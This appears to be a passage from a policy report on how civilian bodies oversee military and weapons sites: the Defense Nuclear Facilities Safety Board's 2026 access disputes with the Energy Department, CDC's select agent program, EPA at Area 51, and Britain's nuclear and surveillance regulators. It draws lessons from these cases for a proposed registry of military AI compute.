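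The Pantex field office endorsed the second request in mid-March 2026, and NNSA's senior safety official had approved it by March 27, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026). NNSA had granted an exemption from the same rule for work on the W88 warhead in 2003, but that exemption was due to end in July 2004.

The exemption took effect at once, so the contractor no longer has to carry out the technical safety requirements or check changes for unreviewed safety questions in those buildings. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026) adds that managers expected most existing practices to continue until the contractor developed new ones. But if workers broke one of the old limits, the contractor would no longer declare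 a violation.

A separate explosives standard still requires the contractor to analyze hazards and install controls. Pantex had been relying on the documented safety analysis to meet that standard, so if the contractor retires the analysis, it will have to write another. The board's inspectors asked how the plant would now control changes and what the "non-intrusive" work allowed in the area included. In May the field office and the contractor were still working out how to apply the exemption.

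NNSA's detailed reasons are not public. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), NNSA refused to give the board the technical reviews behind either exemption because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". One possible argument is that a weapon in storage is less likely to have an accident than one that technicians are taking apart.

The field office did explain a separate request, to stop reassessing earthquakes and other natural hazards at existing buildings every ten years. The board's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 20, 2026* records that the office cited the buildings' strong construction, the small variation in local seismic risk, and the cost of studies that would not make the plant correspondingly safer. An outside regulator might have accepted these ordinary engineering arguments, but it would probably have had to publish its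 decision.

Critics worry that the department was relaxing standards while weapons production sped up. Savannah River Site Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) cites a Seattle Times report that this was happening, and Watkins blamed the same combination in 1989. This does not prove that the exempted buildings are less safe. An inspector who visited a few of them in April found little cracking and no excess of combustible material, but the department had removed the procedure through which outsiders would learn if that changed.

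### What would carry over to a registry

An agency that counted its own chips would share some of the Energy Department's advantages. Its staff already have clearances, know which rooms hold the machines and can check a count without arranging a visit. Contractors run El Capitan at Livermore and Venado at Los Alamos, so the department could probably require chip counts quickly by adding an order to their contracts. It added a safety order to Fermilab's contract in under two weeks. A later secretary could cancel the chip-count order just as easily.

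The pressure to put production ahead of oversight would be weaker with an AI compute registry than at the Energy Department's weapons sites, at least until registration brought limits on training. This is because counting chips causes almost no delay, whereas a safety analysis can hold up weapons work for months.

The argument from expertise is much less persuasive for a registry. Judging whether a building full of nuclear explosives needs a full safety analysis takes years of training, and qualified engineers may still disagree. Counting chips is closer to a problem that Pantex technicians solved in March 2026, when the serial number on a weapon component did not match its container. The board's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 10, 2026* describes how they opened the matching container and found that someone had swapped two components of the same design,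 so the total was still correct. A cleared outsider with an inventory list could have done the same check, so a defense agency would need some reason other than expertise to insist on counting its chips without outsiders.

Exemptions would damage a registry more than they damage safety regulation. The exempted buildings at Pantex still appear on maps, and inspectors can still walk through them. Exempting chips from a count would remove them from the national total, so an agency should be able to exempt only details such as a cluster's address or purpose.

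Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a false record of AI compute. Fernald's neighbors had their own evidence because uranium had reached their wells, but an undeclared cluster leaves no similar evidence nearby.

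## What can the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board see and do?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a small civilian agency that monitors how the Energy Department regulates its own weapons sites. The board has a legal right to nearly any information it considers necessary for nuclear safety at those sites, including classified information, but it can't order anyone to act on what it finds. For most of three decades the department gave the board what it asked for. In 2026 the department began to refuse, and the board had no quick way to make it comply. A civilian registry that could ask about military compute but had no power over it would be in much the same position.

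### Five experts and their staff

Congress created the board in 1988. Under the law reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the president appoints five members from civilian life and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety and have no significant financial ties to the Department of Energy or its contractors. No more than three may belong to the same party.

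The board's staff do most of its work. About 110 people, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs, cover about 100 facilities at 10 sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The board assigns resident inspectors and other technical staff to five of the sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge, which includes the Y-12 weapons plant. The inspectors report every week, and engineers responsible for the other five sites report every month. The board publishes these reports, and much of what outsiders know about the safety exemptions at Pantex comes from them.

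The Secretary of Energy must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that it "considers necessary" for its work. Contractors must give it the same access, but only to the extent that their contracts require it or they consent. The Secretary may refuse information to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The Secretary also grants the clearances, so the department has some control over who inspects it.

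Of the four powers that make up jurisdiction, the board has the first two and lacks the others:

| Power | What the board has | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, even for classified information | No penalty for ignoring one |
| To check | Inspectors on site, access to people and data, subpoenas | Staff need clearances from the department |
| To order | Nothing; it can only recommend | Its advice may not delay construction of a new facility |
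| To punish | Nothing | It can only publish its findings and tell Congress |

The board could try to enforce access with subpoenas, but this would be easier against a contractor than against a federal agency. If a person defies a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can treat further defiance as contempt. If the subpoena were directed at an agency, one executive agency would be asking a judge to act against another, and the presumption that "person" excludes federal agencies would again be an obstacle. Neither of the board's 2026 reports to Congress on access mentions using a subpoena.

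### From a draft to the Secretary's decision

The board's most formal tool is a recommendation to the Secretary, which goes through these steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final version and publishes it, except for any classified parts.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more.
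4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out. If it needs longer than a year, it must explain the delay to Congress.

Even a recommendation that the Secretary accepts at once can take about 17 months from draft to completion without anyone missing a deadline. A similar procedure would be too slow for a training run that lasts a few months. For an imminent or severe threat, the law provides a faster route in which the president decides, but the board still only advises.

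Even when the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the department may not carry it out on time, as happened with Recommendation 2020-1. The board had found that the department's nuclear safety rules lacked requirements needed for adequate protection. The department drew up a plan, which the law requires only for recommendations, or parts of them, that the Secretary accepts. The plan's main commitment was a new order on nuclear safety, due in December 2024. Experts from industry, the department and the board helped to draft the order. But Lee (2026), by then the board's only member, told Congress in January that the department had said in May 2025 that it couldn't estimate when it would finish the order or two other items. The order was still overdue in July 2026.

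The department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium facilities at Savannah River. Tritium is a radioactive gas that boosts the power of warheads. The board worried that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could release the gas and harm people working near the facilities. After the rejection, the board used its power to require information. In October 2023 it required a yearly report and briefing on the department's progress in upgrading safety systems there, so the department was evidently doing some of the work anyway. The department then missed the April 2026 deadline for the report. The outcomes of the accepted and rejected recommendations differed less than one might expect.

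The board has influenced events more through what it makes public. Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* describes how, in 2010 and 2011, the board's staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about a waste treatment plant at Hanford. Congress held hearings, and the plant's design changed. The contractors, who denied wrongdoing, later paid $125 million to settle a federal case. A GAO official told Malone that the board works through "the power of persuasion". This influence depends on the department wanting to avoid embarrassment.

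### Where the remit stops

The board's remit covers "defense nuclear facilities", which are roughly the places where the department makes nuclear material, or uses it in significant amounts, for national security, along with most of its nuclear waste stores. The law excludes the Navy's reactor program and the transportation of nuclear explosives and material. The board evidently doesn't think the transport exclusion covers trips within a site, because its latest recommendation, from January 2024, was about moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. The board had found that the laboratory hadn't analyzed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

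A supercomputer isn't a defense nuclear facility, even when it simulates nuclear weapons. The board's staff can inspect nuclear buildings at Lawrence Livermore, but they would have no reason to count the chips in El Capitan, the lab's supercomputer. Congress would therefore have to change the law to add a registry to the board's duties.

The remit also excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons", so the board does not judge whether a warhead's design is safe. But in the next sentence of the statute, Congress gave the board access to any of the department's weapons information that it needs for its own functions. This access matters most at Pantex, where technicians take live weapons apart inside buildings that the board oversees. An inspector can't judge whether a bay is safe without knowing what could set off the weapon in it.

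### The first dispute, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's report on a board hearing about the order. The order also let the department decide for itself what access was appropriate and withhold deliberative material (drafts and internal advice).

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act changed the board's statutory right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of how hazardous the department considered a facility. It also added the word "only" before the two grounds for refusing a person information. The Secretary had to give written notice of any refusal, and the department and the board each had to report refusals to Congress twice a year. The act also barred the board from publishing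 protected information it received, including deliberative material.

In October 2020 GAO criticized the order for trying to let the department, rather than the board, decide what access the board needed. It also concluded that the board had been entitled to deliberative material even before Congress changed the law. The department replaced the order with Order 140.1A, but the department and the board still interpreted it differently. At the urging of the House Appropriations Committee, they negotiated a memorandum of understanding and signed it in February 2022. The memorandum covered access to sites, people and information, and a supplement added details that June.

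By then the department had stopped refusing requests, turning down none in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*. The clearer law may have helped, but a new administration also took office in January 2021, and the dates don't show which mattered more.

### A board with one member

The defense act for fiscal 2020 also made vacancies on the board more likely. In 2018 outside reviewers had blamed the board's poor performance on hostility among its members. To ensure turnover, Congress barred members from staying past the end of their terms unless their departure would leave the board without its quorum of three.

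The board first fell below the three members it needs for a quorum under President Biden, from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The term of the acting chair, Summers, ended that October. Members can stay past the end of their terms to preserve a quorum, but Summers could not because the board no longer had one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025), this left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027.

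For up to a year after the board loses its quorum, the law lets the chair use most of the board's powers "in consultation with" another member, who must also agree to any recommendation. That year ended on January 31, 2026. On a strict reading, the chair lost this authority in October 2025, when there was no longer another member to consult. Either way, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations.

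Without a quorum, the board's staff could still inspect sites, write reports and ask for information. Officials told GAO that the board would be unable to hold hearings, though the statute expressly allows fewer than three members to hold them. It is less clear whether a lone member can issue a subpoena, because the law gives that power to "the Board or a member authorized by the Board", and a board without a quorum may be unable to authorize anyone.

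Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements for the department. This let the board keep requiring reports from the department, but on weaker legal ground. A lawyer for the department could argue that an acting chair can't delegate powers that come only from a full board or the stopgap. Some career officials at the department blamed the missing quorum when they failed to answer requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. In 2025, department officials had told GAO that the number of members made no difference to their daily dealings with the board.

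Filling the seats takes a long time. Both members serving in 2025 had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so the newest member was sworn in nearly two years into a five-year term. When a term ends, the president has 180 days to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the law sets no penalty for missing this deadline. For Summers's seat, the deadline passed in April 2026.

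The White House told Malone in the fall of 2025 that it was interviewing candidates. The Senate had received no nominations as of that November, according to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), a report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which also serves the board.

### The memorandum of March 10, 2026

The second dispute began with delays. According to Lee's January report, the department had left several requests unanswered but had not formally refused any. The most serious concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada for experiments with nuclear material. NNSA's leaders were considering exempting it from rules on fire suppression and worker safety, although NNSA's own experts had found the exemption technically unjustifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the exemption, and in that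 time NNSA conditionally approved it without the board's advice and without formally refusing the discussion.

NNSA began openly refusing the board in late January. It had long let the board's staff listen to a regular safety call among its sites, but it withdrew that access and on January 28 declined to restore it. The next day its Nevada office stopped sending the board's staff its regular reports, and in February it cut off their access to its databases.

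On March 10 James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office sent a memorandum to field office managers. They wrote that some field offices had complained that board staff were seeking more access than the law allowed. They said field staff should keep cooperating with requests within the board's authority, but should not give the board draft rules or deliberative material, accept any role for it at non-defense or non-nuclear facilities, or help it with the excluded subject of weapon safety.

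The instructions for doubtful cases probably mattered more than this list. An employee who was unsure about a request was to provide nothing, tell the board that the department needed to review it, and refer it to headquarters and the lawyers. The board's staff had been used to getting material by asking whoever had it. Now any employee's doubt was enough to stop a request, and the memorandum set no deadline for the review. The memorandum also overrode conflicting department orders until the department could rewrite them.

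The board's staff raised the refusals with the Nevada office's lawyer on April 16, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The staff also walked through facilities at the site that day, so they still had physical access while the Nevada office was withholding documents.

In a letter of April 29, Lee (2026) set out the board's legal objections to Energy Secretary Chris Wright and asked for a response within 30 days. Wright had not responded by July 10, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that its problems with access were the most significant in its history. It listed eight explicit denials since January:

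| What the board asked for | Reason that NNSA gave |
|---|---|
| To hear the regular safety call among NNSA sites | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
| The Nevada office's regular reports, unredacted | Parts concerned facilities outside the board's remit |
| The Nevada schedule of safety documents, unredacted | The same |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | They contained deliberative material |
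| To observe meetings on plans for NNSA's buildings and equipment | The plans were not final and mostly concerned facilities outside the remit |
| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | They were internal documents |
| To observe a council that plans subcritical experiments | None, beyond an "internal review" |
| That council's schedule of experiments | It went beyond the board's mission |

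(Subcritical experiments test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.)

NNSA did not claim in any of the eight cases that the people asking lacked clearances. The board also listed 17 overdue reports, documents and meetings as "constructive" denials, meaning the delay amounted to a refusal, though events had already made two of them moot.

All eight refusals concern documents, calls and meetings rather than entry to a building. An inspector on the floor can see how people are working today, but needs schedules and planning meetings to learn what they intend to do next year while advice could still change those plans. For a compute registry, the equivalent would be an inspector who can count the chips in a hall but can't see the order for the next 50,000.

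### Redactions in Nevada and testers at Pantex

The board oversees some facilities at the Nevada National Security Site but not others, and the site managers' reports cover both. When NNSA resumed sending the board those reports in March, it blacked out whatever it classed as "non-DNF" (not defense nuclear facilities). The board has no duties at an ordinary workshop, but a fire or power failure there could affect a nuclear building next door. Without reading a blacked-out paragraph, the board's staff can't tell whether it describes such an event or whether NNSA classed it correctly.

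At Pantex the uncertainty was about the electrical testers that technicians use when they assemble, take apart or refurbish nuclear explosives. Stray current from a tester could be a serious hazard. The testers also confirm that certain safety components inside the weapon work, and the plant's safety documents rely on those components. The board's staff asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories, and NNSA met with them twice in January and February.

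On March 11, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its support for the review while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later, it had not announced a conclusion. The testers can fairly be described as part of a weapon's safety or as part of a plant's safety, so they are hard to classify under any definition. By calling its decision a pause, NNSA avoided formally denying the request, but the board still couldn't do the review.

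### Two readings of the same law

The board bases its argument on the words "considers necessary". In its view, Congress let the board judge what it needs and left the Secretary only two grounds for refusal, both about the individual asking. The Secretary could keep warhead drawings from a staff accountant, for example, but could not deny the board's engineers all information on a subject.

The department relies on the rest of the same sentence, which covers only access that the board needs "to carry out its responsibilities". It argues that those responsibilities don't extend beyond the board's remit, and that if the board could set its own limits, it could demand files on anything the department does, including physics research with no military purpose. The memorandum also cites the president's authority over the executive branch and a need to keep internal deliberations private, but these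 points have little to do with the statute's wording.

The board has the better case on draft rules. Congress barred it from publishing deliberative material that the department provides, and that ban would have little purpose if the department never had to provide any. The department argues that the board may review only "applicable" standards and that a draft doesn't apply to anyone yet. But many of the disputed drafts would change or remove rules in force, and the board's first duty is to recommend necessary changes to those rules.

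The board also has a strong case on weapons information. McConnell and Sosson cited the exclusion for weapon safety but not the next sentence, which gives the board access to the weapons information it needs. Lee's letter also cites a congressional report on the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1992 and 1993, under which the Secretary was expected to provide such information.

The department has a stronger case on non-nuclear buildings, where the board has no functions. But the board might need information about such a building to judge a nuclear facility next to it, and the statute doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement over that need. The statute allows judicial review of the board's own activities but has no clause allowing the board to sue the Secretary over access. The board's acting general counsel sent these objections to the department's lawyers on March 18 and asked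 for a meeting. Six weeks later, they had neither replied nor scheduled one.

### The position in December 2026

The dispute appears to be unresolved. The department did not immediately comment on the July report, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which announced a November 12 briefing where Connery spoke, reported that the White House had also not nominated enough board members. The association campaigns for arms control and is critical of the department, but its account of the refusals matches the board's own documents.

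The board has only one member, no quorum and eight refusals on file, but it could still tell the public about accidents and near misses within months. It reported that a June fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, was the fourth preventable one at Los Alamos since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). In September, its staff described two narrowly avoided accidents at the department's waste repository in New Mexico, according to *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

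A GAO official told Malone that the office had seen no evidence that the sites had become less safe while the board lacked a quorum, but that was in 2025, before the refusals began.

### What a registry could learn from the board

For most of three decades the board, a civilian agency, sent cleared staff into nuclear weapons plants, received secret information and published regular reports. Neither dispute arose because the board had leaked secrets. This record weakens the claim that civilians can't be trusted with a count of military chips, which is far less sensitive than the design of a warhead.

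The reason for the cooperation is less clear. During most of that time the law guaranteed only "ready access", and the worst refusals came after Congress had strengthened the wording. Energy secretaries seem to have cooperated because they found the board useful, or feared what Congress would say if they didn't. A registry's staff could expect the same pattern, with long periods of good records and then a gap when an administration loses patience. That gap might come when the records matter most. The board complained that the refusals coincided with a large increase in weapons production, and an agency that was rapidly buying chips would have similar reasons to stop reporting. If the annual military total stopped arriving, the registry's staff would at least have a warning.

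Disputes over jurisdiction would be easier to avoid for chips than for nuclear safety. The board's staff must show that a tester or a workshop matters to a nuclear facility, which takes judgment. A registry law could cover every cluster above a certain number of chips, whatever its purpose, and an agency could then dispute little except the count. If the law excluded some clusters, it would need to name someone other than the agency or the registrar to decide hard cases. It should also set a deadline and treat silence after that date as a refusal, so that an agency couldn't stop the process by announcing a review.

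Mixed sites would produce the same kind of redactions as in Nevada. On the hypothetical campus, a defense agency has reserved 20,000 of the 100,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the campus needs 150 megawatts. If the company blacked out the agency's hall, the registrar would see 80,000 chips, which need 120 megawatts, and could infer that the remaining 30 megawatts supplied about 20,000 more. If the hall held 30,000 chips, the campus would need 165 megawatts and the registrar would notice the difference. This check works only if the company reports power for the whole campus. A registry law could therefore let an agency black out a hall's purpose but not the site's totals.

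If an agency refused to declare its chips, a registrar could still use the sellers' records, and Congress can fine a private seller for failing to report a sale. The board had no such alternative when NNSA closed its safety call, because nobody else could tell it what people had said on the call. The board's statute also leaves contractors' cooperation to the terms of their contracts. A registry law should instead require the contracts of companies that run government machines to include a duty to report.

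Vacancies would do less harm to a registry than to the board if Congress gave the registry's routine powers directly to career staff. It is reasonable for five experts to vote on whether to recommend a costly change at a plutonium plant, but recording a chip count or sending a reminder when it is late doesn't need a vote. A registry could have a single director and a deputy who takes over automatically when the post is empty, although a president who disliked the registry might find one director easier to replace than five members.

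## Where do civilian regulators have binding power over military sites?

Some civilian regulators can give binding orders to military and intelligence agencies, unlike the advisory board for US nuclear weapons plants. In 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted an Army laboratory's work on dangerous pathogens, and the Army didn't regain full permission for eight months. In Britain, a civilian regulator licenses the sites that make nuclear warheads, and judges can refuse to let the intelligence agencies tap a phone. The CDC's pathogen program is the closest precedent for a compute registry, because it keeps a register of organizations and its staff can suspend them.

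### A register that can suspend an Army laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates pathogens and toxins listed as "select agents", including anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin. CDC and the Agriculture Department run the program under a law Congress passed in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The law has no exclusion for the armed forces, and it defines "person" to include federal bodies, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule on AI clusters does not.

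At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations, about 30 of them (13%) federal. Five of the eight organizations with laboratories at the highest containment level were federal. To register, an organization must list its agents, the rooms where it will use them and everyone who will have access, and the FBI runs a records check on each person. It must also describe its work, so military laboratories have to tell a civilian regulator what their research is for. In 2024 the program approved 551 changes to the stated aims of registered research.

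Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and they may return without notice and copy records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. An organization also needs approval to transfer an agent, and the recipient must be registered.

The Federal Select Agent Program suspends a registration if a violation puts people, animals, plants or the security of the agents in imminent danger. According to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, such a suspension applies to the whole organization and arrives in a "cease and desist letter". In one such letter, *Suspension of Registration* (2021), the program ordered a laboratory to stop all work with select agents immediately and store them securely. The laboratory had 30 days to appeal, but USDA (2022) records show that work had to remain halted during the appeal. For fines, the program refers the case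 to an inspector general, who for a federal laboratory may be another agency's rather than the health department's.

CDC used these powers in 2019 against the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. A flood in May 2018 had knocked out the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspected in June 2019 and ordered a halt in July. The suspension began on July 18 and interrupted work on an Ebola vaccine, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that’s working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019). Maryland Matters reported that, besides the wastewater problem, the institute had failed to follow local procedures and to regularly retrain staff in the containment laboratories.

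CDC lifted part of the suspension in November. After another site visit, it restored the full registration in a letter dated March 27, 2020. The U.S. Army fixed the problems but maintained that they had never put workers or the public at risk.

CDC kept much of this secret. The 2002 law bars agencies from releasing registration records that show which laboratory holds which agent. When ABC7 obtained the inspection findings for *CDC shut down Army germ lab health concerns*, CDC had blacked out the names of the agents. The public could still learn that a civilian agency had closed the laboratory and roughly why.

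The case is strong evidence that a civilian registrar can stop military work, but the work was medical research that nobody in the field depended on from day to day. An order to switch off a cluster that was analyzing intelligence during a war would meet much more resistance, and no suspension under the program has involved anything similar.

The register also depends on laboratories knowing what they have. In February 2009 the same institute suspended its research after finding problems with its inventory, as FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* described. The count that followed found more than 9,000 vials that weren't in its records. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, the Utah base where CyrusOne now plans a data center, had been shipping live anthrax for over a decade to laboratories that expected dead spores. Years of registration had not prevented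 either mistake. Chips should be easier to count, since they don't multiply and thousands of them are hard to store unnoticed.

### Hazardous waste and the base at Groom Lake

The main US law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, applies to military bases as well as companies. In April 1992, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at its Fernald uranium plant. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal facilities and lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue orders to other federal agencies. An agency can make its case to the head of the EPA before an order becomes final.

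The 1992 act also requires the EPA to carry out annual inspections of federal sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. Under the older law, agencies must give the EPA an inventory of their hazardous waste sites every two years. A military base therefore has to report its hazardous waste sites to a civilian agency, admit the agency's inspectors and obey its orders.

Only the president can exempt a federal site, and only after finding that the exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to one year, and extending it requires a new finding. Each January, Congress receives a list of the exemptions granted in the previous year and the reasons for them.

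The hardest test came from an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. The government would not then acknowledge that the base existed. Former workers and their families alleged that it had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They blamed the smoke for breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes, according to RCFP's *Poisoning case dismissal compelled state secrets privilege*. In 1994 they sued both the Air Force, over the waste, and the EPA, for failing to inspect the base or include it in the inventory.

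The case against the EPA achieved part of its aim, because the agency carried out the inspection and inventory after the workers sued. The court then dismissed it as moot, according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia. In the other case, the Secretary of the Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The judge concluded that a trial was impossible without that evidence and ruled for the Air Force. The appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the workers' appeal in November 1998, according to RCFP's *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998).

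Hazardous waste law normally makes inspection records public, so President Clinton also exempted the base. The 1996 renewal, on GovInfo, exempts the base only from waste rules that would require disclosing classified information to an unauthorized person. Under the 2000 renewal, reproduced by FAS (2000), the exemption does not limit the enforcement of any other legal requirement at the base. President Bush renewed the exemption for another year in a memorandum from the White House (2002).

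The case of a base that the government did not officially acknowledge is probably the best model for exempting a secret cluster. The EPA kept its authority over the base, and its cleared inspectors went in. A registry law could likewise let the president withhold a cluster's entry from the public for a year while the registry still counts its chips.

The workers got much less from the arrangement. They never saw the inspection results, and without evidence they could not get the courts to enforce the law. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the EPA found violations or made the Air Force correct them. When an exemption keeps records from the public, enforcement depends on the regulator's willingness to act without outside pressure.

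### Britain's licensed warhead factories

In Britain, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield. The Ministry of Defence owns both sites, but the company AWE plc employs the workforce and holds the nuclear site licenses, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR, a civilian body, licenses both nuclear power stations and the weapons sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which has applied to the weapons sites since 1997.

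A license carries 36 conditions. ONR inspects the sites and reviews the company's safety case for its nuclear work. It can order an unsafe operation to shut down, and it can prosecute. Parliament excluded one subject, warhead design. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), a team inside the ministry, covers that and the safety of each warhead throughout its life. Fingleton (2025) points out in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that DNSR has no legal powers of its own. It can make recommendations and take a problem to senior officials in the ministry.

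The boundary between the two regulators runs through the assembly process. According to ONR's *Letter of Understanding* (2026), ONR's legal powers extend to the point where nuclear material comes close to explosives. Beyond it, ONR relies on DNSR to confirm that the weapon is safe. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024), advises them to question those assurances enough to understand the risk, and to send any query that touches on weapon design to DNSR. The British regulators have thus agreed in advance on whom to ask, whereas a similar question about the electrical testers at Pantex stopped the American board's review for months.

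The ministry recognizes that inspectors need "unfettered access" to the sites, though a visit to a submarine may need its commanding officer's agreement. In return, ONR consults the ministry before passing on information about an incident and releases details only if the ministry agrees.

ONR's powers depend heavily on who operates a site. The ministry runs the submarine base at Faslane and the warhead depot at Coulport, both in Scotland. As part of the Crown, it needs no nuclear license there. ONR cannot prosecute it or serve the usual enforcement notices, and can at most issue a Crown notice or a formal censure. Under similar rules in the United States, a registrar could take enforcement action against the contractor that runs El Capitan at Livermore but could only reprimand the Army over a cluster run by soldiers.

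ONR has taken AWE to court for safety offenses. AWE paid £1 million in 2018 after an electrical incident injured an employee (ONR, *AWE prosecution reaction*, 2018), and £660,000 in 2020 after a flash of electricity narrowly missed a contractor (ONR, *AWE pleads guilty to Health and Safety offence*, 2020). In October 2024 ONR served an enforcement notice after workers damaged an explosive component, and AWE has since met its terms, according to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*.

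None of the three incidents involved a radiation risk. They show that ONR will punish a weapons contractor for ordinary workplace dangers, but they don't show whether it would halt warhead production against the government's wishes. Fines may also matter less now, because a new one would come out of public money. A private consortium ran AWE at the time of both earlier fines, but the ministry has owned the company since July 2021.

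The British government now plans to combine the two regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, found that a single defense project could face up to six regulators. In November 2025 it recommended merging DNSR into ONR with a separate "defence enclave". The enclave would keep control of submarine reactors in service, withhold allied countries' secrets from the civilian side and continue to apply the military's legal exemptions. The merger would let civilian and military inspectors share expertise, but because of the enclave it would give ONR little new authority over weapons.

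The UK government accepted the merger in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) and promised final plans by the autumn, including a "firewall" for national security. It also plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) consider national security, economic growth and the climate in its decisions, which could make the regulator more reluctant to stop warhead work.

ONR has already become the default lead regulator for projects that involve several bodies, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). On August 1 the energy department took over sponsorship of ONR from the work and pensions department, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The energy department also promotes nuclear power, and some people Fingleton consulted had worried that such a move would weaken ONR's independence.

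The merger was still only a commitment in September (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026) and does not appear to have taken place by early December. The government aims to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The Centre for British Progress found that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway (reported in Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

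### Judges who inspect the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies are harder to inspect than weapons plants because nearly everything they do is secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge appointed by the prime minister, nevertheless has binding powers over MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post to oversee surveillance, including surveillance by the police and armed forces.

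The agencies must give the commissioner any document or information that the office needs, and help its inspectors use the agencies' computer systems. An agency usually needs a warrant approved by both a minister and one of the commissioner's judges before it can intercept someone's calls or hack a device. In an urgent case, the agency can begin with only the minister's approval, but the warrant lapses if a judge doesn't approve it within three working days. The judge can then order the agency to destroy what it collected. If a judge refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the commissioner to reconsider, and the commissioner's decision is final.

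Secrecy restricts what the commissioner publishes more than what the office can see. The staff have security clearances. The commissioner's annual report goes to the prime minister, who publishes it but may first remove passages that would harm national security. Inspectors must avoid jeopardizing an intelligence operation, but the commissioner judges whether an inspection would do so. The US Energy Department, by contrast, has claimed the right to decide what its safety board needs.

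In February 2019, MI5 told the commissioner's office that it might be breaking the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data in one of its computing systems. Inspectors spent a week at MI5 in March. In April the commissioner, Lord Justice Fulford, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and said that its future warrant applications would receive closer scrutiny. MI5 had to show that it was fixing the computing system to keep getting warrants.

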